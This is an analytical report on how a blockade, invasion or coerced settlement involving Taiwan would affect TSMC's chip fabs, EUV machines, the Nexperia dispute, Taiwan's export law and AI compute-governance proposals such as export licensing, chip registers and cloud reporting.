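EUV machines would be the hardest to keep running. Each has about 700,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. ASML keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers in customers' fabs worldwide, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. The chemicals must also suit the machine. Molecules escaping from an unsuitable photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, can contaminate the mirrors, so a replacement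 photoresist needs long testing.

People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carries the story, adds that TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself. "Quickly" could therefore mean weeks or months. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, gives a life of about a year for one important part, the mirror that collects light from the tin plasma. If the mirrors' ages are spread evenly, they have half a year left on average, and the machine time available without new deliveries is

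machine-years = N / 2 + S

where N is the number of machines and S is the number of spare mirrors. With 100 machines and no spares, China would have 50 machine-years. It could run every machine until its mirror wore out, or save the mirrors and run 25 machines for two years.

AI accelerators need little of that time. If a machine makes 1,000 exposures a day, well below its rated speed, and each wafer needs 20, one machine-year covers about 18,000 wafers, or 400,000 large accelerators at the earlier estimate of 22 per wafer. Other parts would fail before the mirrors did, and yields would suffer. But even a tenth of the output 50 machine-years would allow could supply the processors for 2 million accelerators. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would provide more computing power than Chinese fabs could add in five years at their 2026 rate.

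China would struggle to find memory for the processors it made in captured fabs. Two million accelerators need 16 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and South Korea would probably stop selling HBM to China. China would also capture Micron's memory fabs in Taiwan, but those depend on many of the same equipment suppliers as TSMC. A few months of captured production could therefore leave China with a large store of processors that it could not turn into finished accelerators.

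Two Chinese memory makers have lost American support, with different results. Fujian Jinhua was just starting production in 2018 when the United States blacklisted it and American engineers left, and its plant came to a standstill within months. Yangtze Memory lost its American engineers in 2022 but kept producing, because it already had a working fab and experienced staff. Captured TSMC fabs would resemble Yangtze Memory's if their staff stayed and Jinhua's if the staff left. Neither Chinese company used EUV machines, so both cases are better evidence about older processes than about those used for AI accelerators.

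### Could the suppliers and staff deny China the fabs?

Mark Liu said that nobody could control TSMC by force and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Several American analysts agree. McCallion calls captured fabs a "hollow prize" and, like Pham and Scholten, points to foreign supplies that China could not replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could make the fabs useless without damaging them, by barring companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supporting their machines.

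This argument assumes that the embargo would last. Yadav and Reason, who examined Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect governments to sanction China after an invasion but doubt they could keep doing so, because China's economy is much larger than Russia's. Their doubt is reasonable for general trade sanctions, but a ban on servicing EUV machines would be easier to maintain because only ASML would have to obey it. However, abandoning Taiwan would cost ASML far more than the existing Dutch ban on EUV sales to China. That ban has only prevented new sales, whereas TSMC is already ASML's largest EUV customer.

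ASML may be able to disable the machines before they wear out. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had assured the Dutch government it could shut down TSMC's EUV machines remotely. *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, the South China Morning Post's version of the story, attributes this ability to both companies. The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The officials and companies involved also had a reason to let Beijing hear the story, whether or not the system would work in a war. Still, a remote shutdown is plausible because the machines need regular software updates from ASML.

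Remote disabling would matter mostly in the first few months, when the machines could otherwise keep making chips. Neither company has said who would give the order. The Dutch government might hesitate while Taiwan still had a chance of winning, because disabling the machines would also stop production for Apple and Nvidia. If the government waited too long, China might already have the chips it wanted.

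Yadav and Reason assess several ways Taiwan could deny China the fabs on its own. They find a threat to demolish the plants hard to believe. They consider disabling selected equipment more credible, but only as a last resort when defeat is near. They note that individual engineers might act without orders, so the government could not fully control the timing.

They consider an evacuation of staff unlikely. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when they wrote, too many to move during a war, so Taiwan would have to choose the few with irreplaceable knowledge. Taiwan would have to resist successfully for weeks or months to get them out, and it would lose production as soon as those employees left. Some might never return. The plan would also fail if specialists from SMIC could take over their work.

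The employees who stayed might not work well for an occupier. Bloomberg Economics expects some engineers would be reluctant to work even during a siege. An occupying army could force people to come to the fab, but it would have trouble telling a deliberate mistake from an honest one among a thousand process steps. But most employees would have families in Taiwan and need their wages. Many French and Dutch factories kept producing under German occupation in the 1940s, though often at lower output.

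### How China could gain from damaged or declining fabs

The argument that captured fabs would be of little use to China is weakest for older processes. Chinese companies already run hundreds of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, and their engineers know how to maintain them. Taiwan's older fabs would still need Japanese chemicals and American parts, but China could replace more of these than it could for fabs that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC's original 7 nm process did not use EUV. With captured 7 nm lines and their staff, China could make AI processors similar to Huawei's with better yields than SMIC has managed, though it would still need memory chips.

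The knowledge China gained from captured fabs could remain useful after the machines stopped working. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined SMIC in 2017 and led the work on its 7 nm process. Gilli and colleagues doubt that hiring engineers or taking apart a machine would let China copy EUV lithography soon, because most of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and spread among thousands of people at ASML and its suppliers. Their argument is strong for building the machines but weaker for using them, because in Taiwan China would gain whole teams that already work together, along with their records.

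Capturing Taiwan would also give China many working EUV machines and people trained to service them. One of ASML's three main training centers for support engineers is in Taiwan. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in May 2026 that China had neither the machines nor the trained people (reposted in AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us*). A month later, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one machine had reached China. ASML denied it. Reuters had earlier reported that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*. Gilli and colleagues expect only five Chinese machines to reach chipmakers in 2026 and consider them still in development. Taiwan's machines could shorten that work.

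Beijing might also be satisfied with taking the fabs away from everyone else. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* thinks this could be China's aim. He puts Taiwan's share of the world's chip capacity at 22 percent, South Korea's at 28 and China's at 12, and expects China's share to rise to about a third if the other two stopped producing. His own figures give a smaller gain:

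12 / (100 − 22 − 28) = 24 percent

If Taiwan alone stopped making chips, China's share would rise to 15 percent. These numbers cover all kinds of chips, and China's position in AI would improve less, because a cut-off would leave the United States ahead in computing power for years. Denying others Taiwan's chips is still the easiest of China's possible aims, because it requires no one's cooperation.

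### Control without an invasion

Beijing would have a better chance of keeping the fabs running if Taiwan's government agreed to the takeover. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson 2023), a study for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a hypothetical takeover of this kind, in which Chinese forces begin months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. Ships and aircraft have to stop in China for inspection, and most commercial traffic stays away. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that chips, chemicals and fuel for the fabs' power stations will get through.

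By August, food and fuel are running short elsewhere on the island, and TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and SMIC then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the lower price. If TSMC and Taipei accept, Beijing will protect all traffic to and from the island. Otherwise the exercises may continue for months. Collins and Erickson consider this scenario unlikely but think its consequences would be severe enough to plan for.

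The scenario removes most of the obstacles to running captured fabs. The fabs have not been bombed, the engineers still work there, and the machines have been serviced throughout. Suppliers such as ASML currently follow American restrictions because they would rather lose Chinese customers than anger Washington. Collins and Erickson think that could change if the United States had refused to keep Taiwan's sea and air routes open. Beijing could also continue selling chips to Apple and Nvidia, which would give American companies a reason to oppose sanctions.

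A purchase is only one form that a coerced settlement could take. The last column gives rough judgments, not forecasts from a study.

| What Taiwan concedes | Who runs the fabs | Would foreign suppliers stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may buy TSMC's best chips | TSMC, as now | Almost certainly |
| Beijing gets a veto over chip exports and plants abroad | TSMC, under Chinese rules | Probably, as long as American orders were filled |
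| Chinese state companies buy control of TSMC | TSMC's managers, under new owners | Uncertain |
| Beijing governs the island | Managers acceptable to Beijing | Probably not ASML, perhaps others |

Giving China access to TSMC's chips would be a tempting concession for Taiwan because it would leave the island's government and TSMC's ownership unchanged. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list in June 2025 and could remove them. But American rules also bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so China would have to bargain with the United States too. If the United States loosened its rules to end a blockade, it would give up much of what the controls were meant to achieve, even if China had not captured any fabs.

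Collins and Erickson suggest several defences against a forced sale. Taiwan's government, already TSMC's largest shareholder, could take a "golden share" with a veto over any change of control. TSMC could give employees shares that would become void if a Chinese buyer took over. American authorities could declare a coerced sale invalid, and Americans held 41 percent of the shares traded in Taipei when the study appeared. These measures would work best against pressure on the company or a handful of investors, and less well against a settlement that Taiwan's government had signed, because that government would hold the golden share.

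Engineers might resist a Chinese owner as they might an occupying army. Collins and Erickson point out that it is much harder to compel people to do excellent work than to stop them from doing something. Many TSMC executives are American citizens or have children who are, and could leave. But some staff might welcome a settlement that ended months of shortages, and Beijing would have strong reason to leave their pay and managers alone at first. The company might then decline slowly as its best people left, without the fabs stopping suddenly.

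### Would Washington treat Taiwan like China?

Bloomberg Economics warns that the United States could extend its export controls to Taiwan. Hong Kong offers a precedent. The United States stopped treating it separately from China under its export rules in 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law there. That decision did little harm to American companies, because Hong Kong made hardly anything they could not buy elsewhere.

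Timing would favour Beijing. It could stop chip exports to the United States in a day, and American chip stockpiles would not last long. An American ban on parts and servicing might take much of a year to stop the older lines, unless ASML disabled the EUV machines. Washington would probably also face opposition from Japan, South Korea and Europe, whose factories need Taiwanese chips too. Collins and Erickson note that American leaders avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for over a year to protect the US economy, and they think losing TSMC would hurt several times as much.

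Washington could try partial controls, such as letting ASML service Taiwan's existing machines but not deliver new ones. Taiwan's fabs would keep producing chips but gradually fall behind Arizona's. Beijing could respond by stopping TSMC from sending engineers and new processes abroad. The Arizona fabs still depend on both, so for several years each government could seriously damage the other's chip supply.

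### Nexperia and divided control

A dispute over much simpler chips shows how such a conflict can develop. Nexperia, based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, sells more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other basic parts a year. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but most of its finished parts come from Chinese plants, chiefly one in Dongguan that cuts, packages and tests the chips. S&P Global's *Dutch move on Nexperia triggers nervousness among auto suppliers and OEMs* quotes Wingtech's chairman as saying that about 80 percent of this capacity is in China.

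On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year. The government feared that Europe would lose important technology through bad management, according to *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management.

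China had already responded on October 4 by banning exports of certain parts from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Chinese unit then told its staff to ignore the Dutch head office. In *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused the unit of opening unauthorised bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers. In late October, the head office stopped sending wafers directly to the Chinese plants. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said the Dutch "only took over an office building".

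Carmakers in Germany and central Europe ran short of parts within days, according to SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025). The parts were cheap, but approving a substitute normally takes months. Volkswagen and Volvo warned of factory closures, and Lawfare reports that European carmakers found no workaround until January 2026. The Chinese unit was under less immediate pressure. In November, Nexperia estimated that the unit had enough wafers and finished products for several months.

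The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, after China began to allow exports again. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes this as a constructive response to Chinese goodwill. The suspension looks more like a retreat, since the minister gave up the order less than two months into its planned year. But the court's measures stayed in place, and the company remained split.

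Both halves have since tried to replace what they lost. In April 2026 the Chinese unit announced that it would be able to buy all its wafers in China by the second half of the year (van Gerven, 2026, *Nexperia China shifts to full local chip production amid geopolitical split*). BTW Media cautions that public records do not establish who supplies the unit's newer 300-millimeter wafers, how many it gets or how well they work. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and buying from other manufacturers.

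Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that by November 2026, the court-appointed officials regarded the Chinese subsidiaries as separated in practice. The Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the rest of the company or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

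Wingtech owned Nexperia but lost control of it in Nijmegen, while the Dutch court could not enforce its orders in Dongguan. In each place, the government with power over the buildings and staff decided what happened. Buying 51 percent of TSMC would therefore give Beijing little control over the fabs unless it also had influence over Taiwan's government. Even then, the United States could take over the fabs in Arizona and Japan those in Kumamoto, and TSMC might split as Nexperia did.

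A split like Nexperia's would disrupt the supply of AI accelerators for longer. Many companies can make or package a basic transistor, so each half of Nexperia could expect to find some replacements within about a year. If TSMC split, the Taiwanese half could not replace ASML. The American half could make processors, but it would have almost nowhere to package them until the new Arizona plants open. The two halves might keep trading because they need each other's supplies, on terms that the governments would have to negotiate. If those talks failed, neither half could make leading accelerators in large numbers for years.

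## Governance proposals: what they assume about who controls the fabs

Most proposals for governing AI through chips assume that the United States and its partners will keep controlling the fabs. That control depends on Taiwan's consent. In early December 2026, sending an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China without a permit was not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law, although the government had promised to make it one. A blockade would leave few new chips for export licensing to cover, but rules on data centers would keep working as long as the accelerators inside them did. If China coerced Taiwan into a settlement, rules that governments apply at the factory could end up serving Beijing's interests.

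### What the main texts say about the supply chain

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the founding case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a concentrated supply chain makes AI chips easier to detect, withhold and measure. Governments could then see who is building powerful AI, steer chips toward beneficial uses and stop developers who break the rules.

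Sastry and colleagues use market shares as evidence of concentration. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the foundry market for processes of 10 nm and below, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs. They acknowledge that such facts "could change over time, potentially affecting governability", but their discussion of concentration does not consider where TSMC's fabs are or what a war would do to them. A high market share helps whichever government can give the company orders. If Beijing controlled TSMC, that share would let it decide who could build powerful AI.

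*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how soon engineers could make them work, from those already in use to those that are only ideas. It describes export controls as "structurally dependent on manufacturing concentration" and warns that the period in which such concentration makes hardware rules practical is getting shorter. This leverage would decline gradually as more companies and countries learn to make advanced chips, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply within weeks, long before anyone else had learned to replace it.

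International proposals depend on the fabs even more. The "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which Ansari describes, would register chips, build a limit on the number of calculations into each one, and control production much as drug regulators control pharmaceutical plants. Governments would therefore need reliable information from inside the fabs. Satellite images and electricity records can show whether a fab has shut down, but not how many accelerators a working fab has made or who received them.

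For most AI accelerators, that information would have to come from Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise and which could not join most treaties. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's reactors for more than fifty years under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan lost its seat at the agency in the early 1970s. Inspections alone were not enough, because Taiwan ended its secret nuclear weapons programme in 1988 only after one of its scientists defected and the United States insisted. A chip treaty could copy the arrangement, but China would have to accept inspectors in Taiwan under an agreement that Taiwan had signed.

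### Allied control needs Taiwanese law

The US Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC has to obey it. A trading company that buys finished servers in Taiwan and ships them to China through Japan has much less to fear from US enforcement. Stopping it falls to Taiwan's customs officers and prosecutors, who enforce Taiwanese law.

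Until now that law has hardly covered AI chips. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to find another offence, such as falsifying documents, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a June Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. Taiwan made its first known arrests of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026. Taiwan requires export permits for listed strategic goods, but its list for China contains only 12 classes of chipmaking equipment and no chips, according to PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster. The list for other restricted destinations has more than ten thousand items, according to a legislator quoted by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Since June 2025 companies have also needed permission to supply Huawei and SMIC, but that rule does not cover Chinese buyers in general.

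In August prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Customs officers seized another 56 before they left. At the usual eight accelerators per server, the 74 held about 600. That is a tiny part of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled, so either the gangs in Taiwan smuggle only a small share of the chips or most of their shipments got through.

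Taiwan promised to tighten its export controls in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in February 2026. In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would join the list of controlled goods but gave no date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The restrictions may cover all customers in China. Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party want to go further and amend the Trade Act.

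| | The ministry's plan | The legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing Article 13 of the Trade Act | A new Article 13-2 |
| Who decides | The economy ministry, by announcement | The legislature |
| What it covers | AI servers and advanced chips | Certain chips, key wafer materials, parts and equipment, including shipments through third countries |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500 | Ten years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million (about $320,000) |
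| Position in early December 2026 | Under review, with no start date | Public hearing on November 2 |

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports the ministry's maximum penalty. The figure for the bill's maximum penalty comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Taiwanese newspapers. On December 6 the ministry was still "reviewing supporting measures" and would not give details, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

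At the hearing, several scholars objected to the form of the law, telling legislators that Article 13 already gave the ministry enough power and that a list was easier to update than a statute. Newtalk reported in June that Chung Chia-pin, the DPP legislator behind the bill, and the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group that supports it, had accused the ministry of ignoring the loophole for years. Other critics worry about following Washington too closely. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommends checking older American blacklistings one by one instead of adopting them all automatically.

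Companies have more to lose. Kung said in July that wider controls would affect industry and needed study by several ministries. The American licence rules for Southeast Asia, in force since November 19, have already led the server maker Gigabyte to hold back some orders to the region, which brings in 20 to 25 percent of its server business, according to 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site. Economists in Taipei warned in the same report that China's new rules against foreign sanctions could put Taiwanese engineers in Shanghai at legal risk. China's Taiwan Affairs Office said in October that attempts to hold back Chinese technology companies were the real threat to the chip supply chain.

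Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry plans to match Taiwan's rules to the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Even if it does, the match may not last. The DPP has no majority in the legislature, so its bill needs opposition votes. The ministry can extend its list without them, but a later government could shorten it just as easily, and Taiwan elects its next president in January 2028. Taipei also made these promises in return for lower American tariffs, and it could reconsider if Washington raised them again.

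Taiwan is reluctant to use chip exports as leverage. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, then reversed the decision two days later. So the United States can count on Taiwanese help against smugglers, but it should not assume that Taipei will agree to every new restriction, especially one that invites Chinese retaliation.

### Five mechanisms in five situations

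Proposals usually combine several mechanisms, which depend on Taiwan to different degrees. Export licensing restricts which foreign buyers can get chips. Chips could be registered individually at the factory so that regulators can track them later. Features built into chips could check their location, measure how much computation they do, or switch them off. Cloud providers could report customers who use very large amounts of compute, and inspectors could visit fabs under a treaty.

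Ansari rates export controls, physical inspection and the use of cloud providers' records as ready now. A chip register would need some engineering, and reliable metering and off-switches need research. The table adds a rough judgment of how well each mechanism would work if control of the fabs changed.

| | Today | Fabs spread among allies | Blockade | Destroyed fabs | Coerced settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
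| Export licensing | Works, with smuggling | Works if every producer keeps the same rules | Few new chips to license | Few new chips for years, and many of those Chinese | Beijing can block or redirect exports |
| Counting chips at the factory | Possible if Taipei and TSMC agree | Possible, at more sites | No new entries, and old records go out of date | Starts again at rebuilt fabs | Beijing could falsify the count |
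| Features built into chips | Mostly in development | Work wherever designers have chips made | Share of chips with them stops rising | Share stays fixed until new fabs open | Designers hold the keys, but the fab could tamper |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Works where the law requires it | Unchanged | Keeps working | Keeps working while old chips last | Keeps working outside China |
| Treaty inspection of fabs | No treaty, and Taiwan is hard to include | More governments must agree | Inspectors cannot get in | Little left to inspect in Taiwan | Needs Beijing's permission |

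### When supply stops

Of these proposals, reporting by cloud providers would work best in a blockade because it applies to chips already running. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rule binding them would cover most of it. The rule would also become more valuable as the supply of new chips ran out, because a developer who wanted more compute would have to rent or buy existing accelerators, and the owners would know about it.

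Export licensing would matter less, but officials could still control the resale of old accelerators and the output of any packaging plants outside Taiwan. The American rules of November 2026 also target Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in third countries. In a long blockade, these rental restrictions would matter more than controls on sales, because China could still try to rent chips it could no longer buy.

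The value of built-in features would depend on when the blockade started. If installed compute grows by a factor of g each year, the share of it made in the last t years is

share = 1 − g^(−t)

If total compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its recent rate, chips with a new feature would make up 37 percent of it six months after they first shipped, 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. A blockade would hold the share at whatever level it had reached. The same calculation applies to a register of new chips, although governments could raise its coverage by asking owners to declare the accelerators they already had.

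Fast growth therefore lets new rules cover most compute quickly, but only after engineers finish the features the rules require. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that chips with it would take another four years to spread. The formula suggests that two years would be enough for them to make up most compute, for a total of three and a half to six years. If the yearly risk of invasion is 3 percent, the chance of an invasion within that time is 10 to 17 percent. At the prediction market's 10 percent, the chance is 31 to 47 percent.

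Destroying the fabs would have the same initial effects as a blockade, but those effects would last for years, and China would gain a larger share of the remaining production. By the earlier estimates, the rest of the world could package at most about 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year without Taiwan, and Chinese designers would add about 0.9 million. Nearly 40 percent of new compute would come from companies outside allied control. But governments would be paying for many of the new fabs, so they could insist on a chip register and access for inspectors before production began.

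### When Beijing gains influence over working fabs

Under a coerced settlement, the fabs would keep running, and a factory count would look much the same as before. Its weakness would be yield, because nobody outside a fab knows exactly how many good dies come off each wafer. A fab that wanted to hide chips could report a lower yield than it achieved:

hidden dies = wafers × dies per wafer × (true yield − reported yield)

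At the end of 2025, TSMC could package the dies from about 50,000 wafers a month, assuming 64 dies per wafer and a true yield of 70 percent. If the fabs reported a yield of 65 percent, they could hide 160,000 working dies a month. That is enough for nearly a million large accelerators a year, more than Huawei produces. Yields change by more than five points as engineers improve a process, so a regulator relying only on the fabs' reports could easily miss the discrepancy.

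Inspectors could check the number of accelerators on the register against a second count, South Korean deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method when they compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves. The memory check would work less well if China learned to make enough of its own memory.

Built-in features would give designers some protection. Nvidia would hold the cryptographic keys that authorise each chip, and Beijing would not get them by controlling TSMC. But the fab prints the circuits that check the keys. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, using up to 400 million transistors in total, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. A fab could alter some of these blocks on selected wafers, and the designer might have to take finished chips apart to find out. Designers could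 test random samples, but the samples would not include chips that the fab had made in secret.

Washington and Beijing could each damage the other's chip supply, so they would have to negotiate export licensing. Treaty inspections might become easier to agree on, since Taiwan's legal status would no longer be an obstacle. But inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter, and Beijing could withdraw it at any time.

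### Spreading fabs among allies

The most popular response is to build more fabs in friendly countries. American administrations of both parties have funded or pressed for this, and McCallion recommends it as an alternative to fighting for Taiwan. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone is $265 billion, and building fabs abroad might also weaken Taiwan's deterrence.

Spreading production also changes how many governments have to cooperate. If several countries each control a necessary step, any one of them can deny chips to a buyer. If several countries can each make the whole product, all of them have to refuse. Suppose three governments each have a 90 percent chance of enforcing a rule, independently of one another. The chance that the rule holds is

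- 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent if each government controls a different necessary step
- 0.9³ = 73 percent if each has fabs that could supply the buyer alone

The invented numbers illustrate a real difference. If Taiwan, the United States and Japan could all make and package accelerators, a buyer would need only one of them to be careless or to want the business. Shared dependence on ASML would limit the damage, because every new leading-edge fab would still need its machines. But Dutch controls on those machines could not stop finished chips from reaching smugglers, so the fab countries would have to write matching export rules and exchange customs records. This would still be better for governance than losing most of the supply in a blockade.

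### Stockpiling chips

The main argument for stockpiling comes from economic models in which chip supplies outside Taiwan run out within weeks or months. A reserve of AI chips would be expensive. TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 was enough for about 1.1 million large accelerators a month. At $30,000 each, a typical price for Nvidia's recent processors, one month's supply would cost about $34 billion. If the chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, holding them would cost another $10 billion annually, although a government could reduce this by selling old stock and replacing it.

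The reserve would add only about 8 percent to the compute installed at the end of 2026, and filling it would take chips from customers who are already waiting. It would be useful for governance because a government would hold it. During a blockade, a government with a million accelerators in storage could release them only to developers who accepted safety tests or inspections, and export officials would again have chips to allocate. The government could also use this power to favour the military or its preferred companies.

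### Putting rules on data centers too

Sastry and colleagues recommend considering cloud provider reports and chip registries alongside export controls, and the results in the table support giving data centers more weight. The direct cost is low because providers already record how many chips each customer uses for billing. Sastry and colleagues also warn of risks, including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power for whoever controls access, so they would exempt small amounts of compute from the rules.

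Developers could also evade such rules by dividing one large training run among several providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training could in theory have been split into 58 smaller runs. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so monitoring large data centers still makes sense for now.

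For rules that apply to data centers instead of fabs, American politics is a bigger risk than a conflict over Taiwan. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report some very large training runs by foreign customers, and President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union still has a threshold for general-purpose models, but it relies on figures that developers report themselves. A government that moved its rules from fabs to data centers would depend less on Taiwan and more on Washington, where a new president can revoke a reporting rule, though a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

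### Keeping China partly dependent

Thompson would sell China chips to give it an incentive to keep TSMC working, and Pham and Scholten want narrower controls for a similar reason. Such sales could also help regulators, who can count foreign chips before they reach China and require built-in features, but would learn very little about chips that Huawei designed and SMIC made. An agreement could also combine access to foreign chips with inspections of China's own fabs.

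Selling accelerators to China would give it more compute, which Amodei wants to prevent. Once the accelerators were in Chinese data centers, Washington could not take them back, and a remote off-switch would work only if Chinese engineers failed to disable it. Beijing is already suspicious. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after members of the US Congress proposed that exported AI chips should report their location. A chip that Washington can switch off in a crisis gives China a strong reason to make its own, so adding such controls works against the aim of selling chips to China.

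A limited version might still work, in which the United States sells China chips one or two generations behind its best, with a register and a simple location check but no off-switch. China would get useful hardware that Washington could track for a while, and the American lead would shrink somewhat. The value of this bargain depends on whether China would otherwise make comparable chips within a few years, and so far its production has grown slowly.

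### Could a fragile chokepoint be enough?

Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could reasonably care little whether allied control of the fabs lasts until 2040, because the next few years may be the ones that matter. Over the next five years, a 10 percent yearly risk of invasion leaves an average of 3.7 full years before a war, and a 3 percent risk leaves 4.6. This is a good argument for using export licensing and cloud reporting now, since both already work, but a weaker one for mechanisms that need five more years of development.

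Supporters of a slower pace could add that a supply shock would itself hold back dangerous systems. But developers would keep finding better algorithms while the supply of compute stood still. If compute normally grows by a factor of g a year and algorithms make each chip a times as productive, an interruption of D years delays progress by roughly

delay = D × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, which is close to Epoch AI's published estimate for language models, a one-year cut-off in the supply of new chips would delay AI by about five and a half months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or shorter if developers moved chips from serving customers to training.

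The circumstances would make those months hard to use well. The United States and China might be at war with each other, which would end any talks about limits on AI and give both a reason to use their remaining accelerators for military work. Developers under pressure to catch up might also use less of their scarce compute for safety research. The halt in new chips would include those with better controls. Governments that want a slowdown could get a longer and safer one by agreeing to limit new chips while the fabs are still open to inspection.
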